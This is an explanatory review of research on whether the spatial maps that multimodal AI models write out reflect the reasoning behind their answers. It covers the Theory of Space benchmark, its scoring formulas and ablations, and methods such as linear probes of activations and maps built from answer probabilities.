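# Testing whether a probed map reflects a model's reasoning: oracle conditioning and explicit generation

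## What a probed map is and how it is scored

Multimodal models are AI systems that take in images as well as text. Researchers often test their spatial reasoning by asking, for example, which direction one object lies from another, what someone standing at the window would see, or how to get back to the door. A probed map is a structured layout of objects, positions and facing directions that such a model writes when a researcher asks it to describe a scene. Researchers compare the map with the true layout and use its errors to explain the model's wrong answers. This makes sense only if the written map reflects whatever the model used to answer.

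Researchers need something like a map because a model's answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a model has looked around a few rooms, and a researcher asks it to imagine standing at the sofa, facing the way the sofa faces, and to give the direction of the lamp. The model answers front-left, but the lamp is front-right. The model may have misread the sofa's facing in the image, read it correctly but lost it ten observations later, or held every position correctly but made a mistake rotating them into the sofa's point of view. Each error needs a different fix. Correct answers are ambiguous too. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which introduces a spatial benchmark in eight languages, notes that high accuracy may come from statistical co-occurrences in text rather than from a coherent model of the scene.

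### The benchmark

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models report a map as well as answers. The paper defines theory of space, named by analogy with theory of mind (the ability to model what other people believe), as the ability to construct, revise and exploit an internal spatial belief. Formally, the belief after *t* steps is a probability distribution over possible layouts, and the ideal belief assigns each layout its probability given everything the model has observed and done so far. Here, "internal belief" is used more loosely to mean any information about the scene that the model holds and can use when it answers, whether or not it is written down.

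A program generates each scene, so the researchers know the true map exactly. The standard scene has three connected rooms of 6 by 6 grid cells with four objects in each, twelve in all. Every object has whole-number coordinates and a heading of north, south, east or west. The model learns at the start how many rooms there are and what the objects are called, but not where they stand. It can go to an object in view, turn by a multiple of 90 degrees, or observe whatever lies in a 90-degree field of view. (A further action returns an object's exact coordinates; the models hardly ever used it.)

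Each room comes in a text version and an image version. In the text version, an observation is a phrase such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means up to two grid units away. In the image version, it is a rendered image of 384 by 384 pixels, accompanied by reference images that show how large a unit of distance looks and which side of each object is its front. Because the layouts match, a model that does well with text but badly with images probably has trouble recognizing what the images show, or at least working out positions from them.

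Exploration can also be active or passive. In active exploration, the model chooses its own moves, up to 20 steps, and decides when to stop. In passive exploration, a scripted program explores and the model reads the log, so a poor answer cannot come from having skipped a room. With images, GPT-5.2 answered 57.1% of questions correctly from the scripted logs and 46.0% after exploring for itself, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% and 57.3%. With text logs, GPT-5.2 scored 90.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.5%. Three human subjects, who explored a handful of the image scenes themselves, averaged 96.4%. Both models date from late 2025, so their scores describe systems about a year old. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on the questions but report map scores only for these two.

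Each of the 100 scenes has three questions of each of nine types, which makes 2,700 questions per setting. Five types are about routes, meaning what someone moving through the rooms would meet, and four are about the layout as a whole. The model writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list. The accuracies below are percentages for the image version with fixed logs.

| Question type | What the model must give | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
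|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise direction (route) | Compass direction and distance from one object to another | 47.3 | 63.8 |
| Perspective taking (route) | Where an object lies for someone at another object, facing its way | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| Perspective decision (route) | Which object one is standing at, given a view | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Action to view (route) | Where a target lies after a list of moves and turns | 54.5 | 49.0 |
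| View to action (route) | The moves and turns that lead to a given view | 49.3 | 58.0 |
| Allocentric mapping (layout) | Coordinates of the listed objects, counted from the start | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| Mental rotation (layout) | The order in which objects pass straight ahead during a full turn | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Location to view (layout) | Where an object lies from a given coordinate and heading | 50.3 | 70.4 |
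| View to location (layout) | One's own coordinates, given a view | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Perspective taking, which requires an object's facing direction, is the weakest question type for both models. Allocentric mapping covers almost the same information as the probed map, except for the facing directions. A model's map and its answers are therefore likely to agree on this type, and their agreement is weak evidence of how the model handles the other eight.

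### The map and its score

At each step of exploration, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to write down every object it has seen so far, using JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields. The model gives two layouts. The global layout covers everything seen since the start, placed relative to the model's starting position and heading. The local layout covers only the objects currently in view, placed relative to where the model now stands. In a separate request, they show the model an empty floor plan with marked points and ask which of them it has not yet observed.

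*MindCube* (2025), an earlier benchmark with several of the same authors, gives an example of this general kind of map. In one scene, a white jar is at [5, 5], a white headboard is at [2, 5] and a table with cups on it is at [8, 5], while the camera for the first image is at [5, 6], facing up. Each object gets one position, with no field for alternatives. So if the model's internal belief is a distribution over layouts, the map records only one of them, however honest or skilled the model is. The request about unobserved points recovers a little of the missing information, but only about places, not objects.

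The main score, which the paper calls correctness, applies to the global map at the end of exploration. It is the plain average of three parts. Directional accuracy is the share of object pairs whose direction from one another is right. Facing accuracy is the share of objects whose heading is right. Positional accuracy takes a formula:

positional accuracy = (K/N) · exp(−RMSE/L)

K is the number of objects the model placed and N is the number that exist, so K/N penalises omissions. RMSE is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between an object's true position and where the model placed it. L is the root mean square of the objects' distances from the origin. Dividing by L makes the same error count for less in a large scene than in a small one.

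For example, if a model places 10 of the 12 objects with an RMSE of 2 in a scene where L is 4, coverage is 10/12, or 0.83, and the error term is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Their product is about 0.51. If the same map has 60% of the pairwise directions and 25% of the headings right, correctness is the mean of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.25, or 0.45.

A model that places six of the twelve objects perfectly and omits the other six gets 0.50 for position, almost the same as the model in the example, which places most of the objects but imprecisely. An omitted object lowers the score by the same amount whether the model saw it and forgot it or never walked far enough to see it. A map that puts all twelve objects at the starting point still scores exp(−1), about 0.37, because each object's error is its distance from the origin, which makes RMSE equal to L.

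In the image version, GPT-5.2 averaged 42.0% for position and Gemini 3 Pro 62.5%. GPT-5.2's score is not far above that of the useless pile, although omissions may have lowered the scores of otherwise decent maps. For facing, GPT-5.2 scored 20.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 32.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four headings. Overall correctness was 32.2% for GPT-5.2 and 52.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the text version, overall correctness was 80.0% and 81.4%, and both models scored above 90% for facing.

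Zhang and colleagues use such figures to diagnose what goes wrong inside the model. They infer from the poor facing scores that the models cannot tell from an image which way an object points, which fits the models' accuracy of about 36% on perspective taking. They also diagnose a memory problem. When an object first comes into view, GPT-5.2 places it fairly well on the local map (72.4% for position), but its final global map is poor. The researchers measure stability as the share of checks in which an object's position on the new map is at least as accurate as on the previous one. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 62.0%. They conclude that the models often overwrite correct beliefs with incorrect ones as they explore.

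The diagnosis about memory depends heavily on inferring the model's beliefs from its written maps. If a model's belief about the lamp never changed but its written coordinates varied slightly each time it produced a map, the written position would get worse about as often as it got better. The stability score would then be slightly above 50% even though the model had forgotten nothing. Some variation is likely because the researchers ran both models at temperature 1, a setting at which the same prompt can give different outputs. The contrast between good local maps and poor global ones is better evidence of real memory loss. But it also compares two written outputs, and writing a global layout of twelve objects may simply be harder than noting down the few in view.

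### Probes, proxies and faithfulness

Language model researchers use the word "probe" in two different ways. A prompted probe is a request that the model state its belief in words or data. The JSON map is a report produced this way. A hidden-state probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property, such as an object's position, from the network's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. This kind of probe requires access to those activations and does not depend on what the model writes.

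The term "cognitive map" has split into two meanings in the same way. It goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it in 1948 for the mental layout that rats and people use to find their way. The survey *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists cognitive maps among the structured formats in which models write out spatial relations. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, uses the term for a map-like coordinate system in the activations of a small GPT-2 model trained on random walks through a grid. Evidence of such a coordinate system in one model is not evidence that another model's JSON map is accurate, or vice versa.

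Zhang and colleagues use the probed map as a diagnostic proxy, a measurable stand-in whose errors researchers use to locate the cause of a model's failures. A proxy can serve this purpose without being part of the model's reasoning, as long as it goes wrong when the reasoning does and in the same place.

Faithfulness is a stricter standard. A representation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer, and only plausible if it looks like something that could have. A plausible map can be tidy, free of contradictions and consistent with the answer without being faithful. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies checklists, rubrics and similar structures that language models fill in before a decision. It explains that consistency is not enough because the model may have reached the same decision by a shortcut from the input, and it defines a model as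 faithful only if its final decision causally depends on the structure it wrote. Zhang and colleagues similarly ask whether the map "faithfully reflects the agent's reasoning process".

### Two causal pictures

Whether a map is faithful depends on how it and the answer come about. There are two simple possibilities.

- **Chain:** observations → belief → map → answer.
- **Common cause:** observations → belief, which separately produces the map and the answer.

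In the chain picture, the model derives its answer from the map, so an error in the map carries into the answer, and correcting the map should correct the answer. In the common-cause picture, the map and the answer both come from the same belief, and the answer would have been the same if the model had never written the map. The two may still agree most of the time because they share a source, but they can differ if the model miswrites the map from a correct belief or makes a reasoning error that affects only the answer. Suppose the map in the sofa example has the sofa facing the wrong way. Under the chain picture, the model had the sofa's facing wrong when it answered. Under the common-cause picture, it may have made that mistake only when it wrote the JSON.

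Both pictures come from work on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) set them out and observed that a common cause is hard to detect from the response alone unless the reasoning and the answer openly disagree. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested which picture fits by replacing a model's written reasoning with random reasoning and measuring the change in accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication fell from 81.6% to 4.0%, as expected if the answer came from the written steps. Its accuracy on addition barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.4%, so the written steps hardly mattered there, though a misleading hint in the question ("I think the answer is...", followed by a wrong number) lowered it to 82.6%. In such cases, they say, the reasoning serves more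 to explain a hidden belief than to produce the answer.

So one model can follow the chain on one task and the common cause on a similar-looking one. The nine spatial question types may also differ from each other, and a single answer can mix the two structures. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) handles this by treating written reasoning as a mediator and separating the problem's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the reasoning. For maps, mediation means that the observations affect the answer through the map.

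Most of the benchmark's accuracy figures come from direct answering, in which the model is not asked to write a map before it replies. Unless a map from an earlier probe is still in the model's input, the answer has no written map to pass through, so the chain cannot hold literally. It could still hold in a weaker sense, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are reasoning models that may think at length before they reply, and one of them might write down coordinates as it thinks or work from an internal layout with the same content as the JSON. But the probed map is then at best a copy of those coordinates or that layout, and someone has to show that it is a good copy.

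Zhang and colleagues tried to test whether a probed map reflects the model's reasoning with two ablations, experiments that change one part of a set-up to see its effect. In oracle conditioning, they put the true map in the model's input before it answered, and accuracy rose to about 95%. In explicit generation, they had the model write its own map before answering, and accuracy was slightly lower than when it answered directly. Researchers disagree about how to validate a probed map. Zhang and colleagues hold that the map is a lossy copy of a richer belief but still a good diagnostic, because models with better maps of a given scene tend to answer better. Others prefer to look for the belief in the model's activations or in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, rather than rely on what it writes about itself. Somov and colleagues' view concerns checklists and rubrics, but applied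 to maps it implies that a researcher has to change the map and see whether the answer changes to match.

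## The case for the map as a lossy but useful diagnostic

Before blaming a model's wrong answers on errors in its map, a researcher has to know that the map format includes everything the questions depend on and that the model can reason well from an accurate map. If the format leaves out facing directions, for example, errors in the map can't explain a mistake about what someone on the sofa sees. Zhang and colleagues checked both conditions together with oracle conditioning, which they call the sufficiency test.

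### Answering with the true map

With the true map in the input, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached about 95% in both the text and image versions. The true map removed almost nine-tenths of the errors they made with the scripted image logs.

An example shows why the format should be enough. Suppose the map has the sofa at (2, 3), facing east, and the lamp at (4, 2), where the first number increases to the east and the second to the north. For someone at the sofa facing east, the lamp is two units ahead and one unit to the right. That is an angle of about 27 degrees and a distance of 2.2 units, for which the benchmark's labels are "front-right" and "mid". Nothing else in the scene affects the answer. If the map had the sofa facing south, the same calculation would put the lamp far to the left, outside the 90-degree field of view.

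Zhang and colleagues conclude that the format captures all the information the tasks need, and that the models do badly because they fail to construct an accurate map. The reasoning is simple. A model could hardly score 95% from a map that left out something important, and it could hardly do so if it were bad at the geometry. In the image version, then, most of the 40 or so points that the models normally lose must go missing before the geometry starts. (It is a separate matter whether the models normally reason from anything like this map.)

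### Answering after writing a map

Zhang and colleagues call explicit generation the alignment test. Accuracy fell slightly when the model wrote the map before answering. If the written map held everything the model uses when it answers directly, writing it first should not have lowered accuracy, and might even have raised it, as notes help a person through a long calculation.

They infer from this that there is an externalization gap, meaning that the model's internal belief is richer or more accurate than the JSON it writes. They call the map a "lossy compression" of that belief. JSON could easily lose information this way. Suppose a model is unsure whether the lamp stands at (3, 2) or (2, 3). Both points are about 3.6 units north-east of a chair at (0, 0), so the model can correctly give the lamp's direction and distance from the chair. But the map has room for only one point, and if the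 model picks the wrong one, its map will be wrong even though its answer is right.

The small size of the drop also helps the argument. If the maps had little to do with the belief and the model had relied on them anyway, accuracy should have fallen a lot. A slight fall fits a map that is somewhat worse than the belief, though it also fits other explanations, such as the extra writing interfering with the model's answer.

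Zhang and colleagues also report that better maps tended to go with better answers, for both models and in both versions, so they call the map a "validated diagnostic proxy". They concede that correlation does not imply causation and treat the map as a "robust, albeit conservative, signal" rather than definitive evidence.

"Conservative" presumably means that the map understates what the model knows, so a good map is strong evidence of a good belief, because a model that writes twelve correct positions must have got them from somewhere. A bad map is weaker evidence of a bad belief, which matters because Zhang and colleagues use the map mainly to explain failures. Their conclusions from the two tests are also in slight tension. After the first test, they blame the models' failure to construct an accurate map. But they conclude from the second that the belief is better than the JSON, which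 would mean that some of that failure happens only when the model writes the map down.

### Missing details

Zhang and colleagues describe each test in only a few sentences and give no table for either, so both are hard to judge closely. They report the 95% as a rounded figure for both models and both versions, without a breakdown by question type. For explicit generation, they do not say how large the drop was, whether it was statistically significant, or whether it occurred in both models and both versions.

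The size of the drop matters because a small one could be chance. If they asked all 2,700 questions in each condition and the questions were independent, two runs at 57% accuracy could differ by about 2.6 points through sampling error alone. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but they do not report one.

They also do not say whether they kept the observation log in the input with the true map. If they removed it, the models answered from the map alone, and the result directly supports the claim about the format. Otherwise, the models could have taken some facts from the log. This matters most in the text version, where the models did so well from scripted logs alone that the true map added only about 5 points for GPT-5.2 and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

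Zhang and colleagues repeat both results on their project page without adding numbers. In their article for the Stanford AI Lab blog, they present the diagnoses without mentioning either test or the caveat about conservative signals. They also describe the probe as shifting the question from whether the model got the right answer to whether it actually understands the space, which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper. They have released their code and data, so others could rerun both tests and publish the missing numbers.

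### What the researchers diagnosed from the maps

The map is most convincing as a diagnostic in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the text and image versions. Both versions use the same rooms and have the model fill in the same JSON, so a general difficulty with writing maps should lower the scores in both. The table gives their main figures as percentages. "First sight" is the local map score for objects when they first come into view. Higher is better except for inertia, which measures how far a model sticks to its old map after the scene has changed.

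| Measure | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing, first sight | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Facing, final map | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Facing, stability | 65.4 | 61.8 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| Facing, inertia | 68.9 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Position, first sight | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Position, final map | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
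| Position, stability | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Position, inertia | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |

The facing scores support the diagnosis of poor perception well. In the text version, the observations state an object's facing in words, and both models copy it into the local map almost perfectly, so they can record a heading correctly when it is given to them. With images, they get the facing wrong more often than not as soon as the object appears. That is too early for forgetting to be the cause, so the errors very probably come from misreading the image.

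However, poor facing scores cannot fully explain the models' accuracy of about 36% on perspective taking. Zhang and colleagues award half the marks on those questions for direction and half for distance, and the distance from the sofa to the lamp is the same whichever way the sofa faces. A model that got every position right and every facing wrong would still score 50%, so the models must also have got many distances wrong.

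The diagnosis of memory loss is less certain. With images, GPT-5.2's position score falls by 30 points between first sight and the final map. Gemini 3 Pro's falls by only 6 points with images but almost 13 with text, so its loss is larger where perception is easy. Position stability is also only about 68% in the text version, where the final maps are fairly good. So some of the apparent decay is probably not specific to images, and may come from writing the map rather than from memory. GPT-5.2 also tends to go to each newly discovered door before it has fully explored the room, which lowers its final score too.

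Zhang and colleagues also use the map to test whether self-tracking is a primary bottleneck. They infer the model's estimate of its own position and heading from the global map and compare it with the true values. With images, GPT-5.2 got its heading right 93.3% of the time and scored 64.7% on position, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.8% and 73.9%. They conclude that self-tracking is not a primary bottleneck. *What Lies Beyond the View?*, an earlier abstract of the same work, had listed errors in tracking the model's own movement among the common failures. The diagnosis may have changed because the researchers tested better models, but the abstract doesn't name the ones it used.

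### Failure to overwrite old beliefs

For the last diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four objects after the model had explored the scene, then had it explore again to find out what had changed. The model kept its record of the earlier exploration. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 98% or 99%. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% and 23.9%. GPT-5.2 also took an average of 6.2 more steps after seeing the last changed object.

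The researchers then compared the maps from before and after the change to measure what they call belief inertia. For a moved object, they use the formula

positional inertia = cos θ · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here θ is the angle between the old map's error and the new map's error, both measured from the object's true new position. The distance between the object's old and new map positions is d, and σ is the model's typical position error for objects that did not move. The score is high when the new map's error points back towards the old position and the object has not moved far on the model's map.

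Suppose a model had the lamp at (0, 0) and the researchers moved it to (4, 0). If the new map puts it at (1, 0) and σ is 2, the old and new maps are both off in the same direction from the lamp's new position, so cos θ is 1 and the score is exp(−1/8), or 0.88. If the new map puts it at (4, 1), its error is at right angles to the old one and the score is 0. A model that makes errors in random directions should average about 0, so GPT-5.2's 34.7% with images is evidence of a pull towards the old position, and Gemini 3 Pro's 14.4% of a weaker one.

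The measure for turned objects is cruder. It is the share of objects to which the model gives the same heading on the new map as on the old one, even if the old heading was wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 68.9% with images, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it fails to overwrite its spatial memory. But a model that cannot detect which way a sofa faces might output "south" for that sofa every time, and so score 100% for inertia without using any memory of the old heading. Since both models identified headings so poorly on first viewing, poor perception could account for much of this result.

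### Later use of the probe

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Theory of Space framework to test whether models could help in an evacuation. A model explores an unfamiliar building, records the objects it sees and names the safest room in which to gather people. The researchers tested eleven models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in 16 simulated buildings. These three models are much newer than those in the original Theory of Space study.

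The researchers run the task in two ways. In one, a program stores the model's map and puts it back in the input at every step. In the other, the model gets no stored map but keeps the whole conversation, including every image. Every ten steps, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the model for a full map in the copy, and delete the copy. If the maps stayed in the conversation, the model could use them as notes for later steps, and the probe would change the memory it was supposed to measure.

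Their pilot tests with Qwen models show how much a map can depend on how researchers ask for it. With a fixed JSON format, a model kept listing objects without stopping, including 100 chairs in a room that had 20. Allowing free text fixed this. Asking for the map and the next action in separate requests also filled the map with invented objects. Only 53% of the entries were correct, compared with 74% when the model gave both in one answer. A researcher who relied on the worse maps would have judged the model to be much more confused than a researcher who used the better ones.

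La Malfa and colleagues use the maps to separate objects a model never recorded from those it recorded and later forgot. For open-weight models, the final map contained 56% of the objects they had seen if a program stored the map, but 29% if the model had to rebuild it from the conversation. The researchers attribute 15 points of this 27-point drop to objects the models never wrote down and 12 to forgetting. Gemini 4 Argon kept 97% of what it had written, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 76%. "Forgetting" is a strong word here because the earlier images were still in the input, so a model might still have found a missing object if asked about it directly.

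In their main experiments, the researchers checked the scoring carefully but did not repeat either of the original ablations. They ran a different test on the stored maps. At the end of an episode, they swapped the names of the chosen room and a room of another type, both in the stored list of rooms and in the model's recent reasoning, and asked for the decision again. The objects, doorways and current image stayed the same. Models with public weights moved to the room that now had the chosen room's name in 33% of runs, compared with 9% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. For the three closed models, the figures were 22% and 5%, although Gemini 4 Argon showed no effect.

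So the names in the models' input affected many decisions, sometimes more than the objects the models had recorded. But the researchers changed the names in both the stored list and the recent reasoning, so they cannot attribute the whole effect to the map. The swap also provides no evidence about whether the maps from the deleted copies reflect a model's reasoning, because those maps were never in the input when the model chose a room.

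## The case for reading activations and answer probabilities instead

Zhang and colleagues call the probed map a "direct window" into the model's spatial belief, while other researchers treat a written map as one output among others. If the JSON map loses information about the belief, researchers have good reason to measure the belief before the model turns it into text.

In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) argue for probing a model's activations without relying on its text output, because models can answer many spatial questions through shortcuts in language.

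*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) offers some evidence that maps and answers are separate outputs. Dan rendered scenes of four to eight simple objects on a flat floor and asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash whether statements about them were true, such as whether a cube would fit through a gap. In a separate task, the models wrote a top-down map of each scene as JSON. The answers implied by the maps matched the models' direct answers on 70 to 75% of items, but the two were only weakly related on gap questions where the picture was misleading. Dan suggests that the maps and answers may be "two separate outputs that each lean on the picture", which is a version of the common-cause explanation.

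### How a linear probe works

A multimodal model splits its input into tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is called a hidden state. To train a probe for object coordinates, a researcher runs the model on many scenes with known layouts. For each object, the researcher averages the hidden states of the image tokens that cover it and stores the result, *h*, with the object's true coordinates. A linear probe predicts the x-coordinate as a weighted sum:

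x̂ = w · h + b

Here *w* has one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training consists of finding the *w* and *b* that minimize

Σ(x − x̂)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training scenes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. A second probe of the same form predicts the other coordinate. Training the probes does not change the model.

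The researcher then scores the probe on new scenes, usually with

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average true coordinate. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose three objects are at x = 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 0.5, 2 and 3.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing 2 every time would give a total of 8, so R² is 1 − 0.5/8, or 0.94.

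Wang and Gao trained ridge probes in this way on 1,000 artificial scenes with 16 frames each. They split the training and test data by scene so that a probe could not score well by recognizing a scene it had already seen. Researchers also commonly train a separate probe for each layer, as Baumgartner did with the small GPT-2 model, to find where in the network the coordinates become readable.

Researchers like linear probes because a probe that only multiplies and adds cannot work out much geometry for itself. If it succeeds, the coordinates must already be in a form that is easy to read. Failure is harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), linear probes decoded maps of a grid world from an agent's hidden states with only 39.1% accuracy. Small non-linear networks did better, so the information was there in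 a form that linear probes could not fully read. The decoded maps also became much less accurate after the agent had reasoned, so a researcher who wants to read the belief from activations has to choose when to read it as well as where.

### Grids and charts

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind Theory of Space, tested whether models can write down everything in a very simple image. The researchers showed each model a grid of colored squares and a key such as white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2, and asked for the matching table of numbers. On 12 by 12 grids with three colors, Qwen3-VL-8B got about 35% of the cells right and InternVL3.5-8B about 36%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

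The researchers then tested each model's vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the language model. They trained a probe, a small network that reads each cell's color from the encoder's output, on 8,000 grids and tested it on 10,000 others. On 32 by 32 grids, which have seven times as many cells as the 12 by 12 ones, the probes for both models got 100% of the cells right. On 48 by 48 grids, the probe for InternVL got 98.8% and the probe for Qwen 72.3%. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the gap "Digital Agnosia", after the neurological condition in which people can see an object but not recognize it.

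Some of the errors seem to come from the writing itself. The two open models became less accurate towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as they might if they lost track of position while writing. Adding colors also had opposite effects on writing and probing. With ten colors instead of three, the share of cells that Qwen wrote correctly on 6 by 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, while its probe's accuracy on 48 by 48 grids fell from 72.3% to 54.4%. If the written table were just a noisy copy of what the encoder holds, more colors should have lowered both scores. The researchers think that a varied grid gives the model more landmarks as it writes.

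GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models whose maps were scored in Theory of Space, were also tested on copying grids. GPT-5.2 copied 94% of the 12 by 12 grids without a mistake, and Gemini 3 Pro copied all of them. On 20 by 20 grids, GPT-5.2 copied none perfectly and Gemini 3 Pro copied 47%. A probed map lists only twelve objects, so these models probably don't lose their place while writing one. They could still lose information in other ways, and copying a flat grid is much easier than combining views of three rooms into a single layout.

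*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to writing a map. The researchers showed three open models scatter plots with up to 16 points, each with its own combination of color and shape, and asked for the points' coordinates. As the plots became more crowded, accuracy fell from 91% to 20% for LLaMA-3.2 and from 60% to 20% for LLaVA-OneVision, while InternVL3 stayed close to perfect.

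For each layer, the researchers trained 16 linear probes, one for each kind of point, such as "red square", using 1,200 images for training and 400 for testing. The test images put the points at combinations of x and y that were absent from the training images, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing positions. In the vision encoders of all three models, the probes got 100% of the positions right, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer.

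The probes did worse in the language layers. Their accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the handoff from vision to language.

This complicates the claim that models encode more than they write. Information in the encoder counts as part of the internal belief only if the model can use it, and the language layers may never receive all of it in a usable form. InternVL3 kept the positions readable in its language layers and wrote them accurately, while LLaVA-OneVision lost them and wrote them badly. For these two models, the written coordinates may be quite a good guide to the position information available to the language model.

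### Layouts inside the language model

Dan's probes are more relevant here because they read hidden states within the language model. Dan could not access the hidden states of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so the probes cover two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes are ridge regressions that predict how far away each object is and how far to the side, using 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes.

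At layer 16 of the smaller model, the probe predicted distance with an R² of 0.93. In the same model's written maps, the ratio of depth to width was only a quarter of the true ratio. Dan then used each layout to work out whether the statements about the scene were true. The table gives the percentage of correct results, with the models' own answers for comparison.

| Source of the judgment | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
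|---|---|---|
| Layout read by the probe | 80.2 | 70.8 |
| Layout the model wrote | 31.5 | 38.1 |
| The model's own answer | 61.8 | 63.3 |

The comparison favors the probe, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the models hold more than they write. Dan points out that the probe was trained on true layouts, while the model had to draw its maps without any practice. The probe also received the exact outline of each object. The maps score low partly because the marking counts a statement as wrong if the map makes it too close to call.

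Training also lets a probe correct systematic errors. If a model writes every distance at half its true value, its map will score badly, even though doubling the distances would recover the layout. A probe learns that kind of correction from its training data. A fairer test would fit the same kind of correction to the written maps before comparing them with the probe. This might help a good deal with stronger models, because the maps by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also squashed depth but mostly put the objects in the right order from near to far.

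Wang and Gao found a much fainter layout. They probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which saw each scene from a moving camera. Their probes recovered an object's color and shape almost perfectly but its position only in part. To bring out the position, they averaged the hidden states of an object, such as the red cube, over many random scenes. Averaging roughly cancels out the positions and leaves what the model encodes about the object's color and shape. They removed that part from each hidden state, and in the middle layers the remainder resembled the physical layout more closely.

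Their behavioral test is consistent with this. In 50 scenes, swapping the objects' colors without moving them changed 41.0% of the model's answers about the order of distances, and scrambling their positions changed 48.6%. So even where a probe can find a layout, the model's answers may depend heavily on something other than that layout. Theory of Space is closer to this task than to Dan's, because the model has to combine several views instead of reading one picture. That is a reason not to assume that GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro has an accurate internal layout despite its poor JSON.

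### Maps from answer probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. Those probabilities can reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in the written answer, and researchers can read them without access to the activations.

*AnswerMap* (2026) uses them to find where in an image a model locates something. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows the model one band at a time, asking whether the object is in it. It records the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The value for each cell of an 8 by 8 map is the product of two probabilities:

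M(i, j) = p(yes for row i) · p(yes for column j)

If the model gives 0.9 for the third row and 0.8 for the fifth column, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. If it gives 0.1 for the sixth column, the neighboring cell gets 0.09. The average of the cells' centers, each weighted by its value minus the lowest value, gives a single location. The whole map takes 16 questions.

The researchers compared this location with the point a model gives when asked directly where an object is. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model, the location from the map fell inside the correct box 57.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the model's own point. They conclude that the model's belief is intact and that the problem is how it expresses that belief.

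However, formatting could explain most or all of the 11-point gap. On 30% of the queries, Lingshu-7B did not produce a point that the researchers' program could read, and they counted these as misses. About two-thirds of the readable points were right, which is better than the map, but those queries may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that pointing was the better method. The model did fail to express what it knew, but a researcher could see this kind of failure without a map.

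With Qwen3-VL-4B the result was reversed: the model's own points were right 94.5% of the time on the same benchmark, compared with 67.5% for the map. The model could hardly have pointed so much more accurately than the map from probabilities if that map simply were its belief. This map loses information too, partly because the model sees each band in isolation. It may therefore fail to recognize an object that the cut goes through, or to understand a description like "the cup left of the plate". The map also shows false positions when there are two matching objects, because it lights up all four places where their rows and columns cross.

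Theory of Space would need a different version, since a model that has explored three rooms has no single image to divide. A researcher could ask whether the lamp is at each possible grid position and record the probability of "yes". If the model were uncertain between two positions, both should score highly. This would still be a prompted probe, and the questions could affect the result, but it would come closer to the distribution that Theory of Space defines as a belief.

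### Can a probe find too much?

The main objection to hidden-state probes is that they can find information the model never uses. A good enough program can work out the lamp's position from the pixels in an image file, but nobody would say that the file believes anything about the lamp. Hidden states are computed from the image, so they may carry much of its information without the model using it. Tartaglini and colleagues accept that their own probes may pick up features that the model doesn't use or uses for something unrelated.

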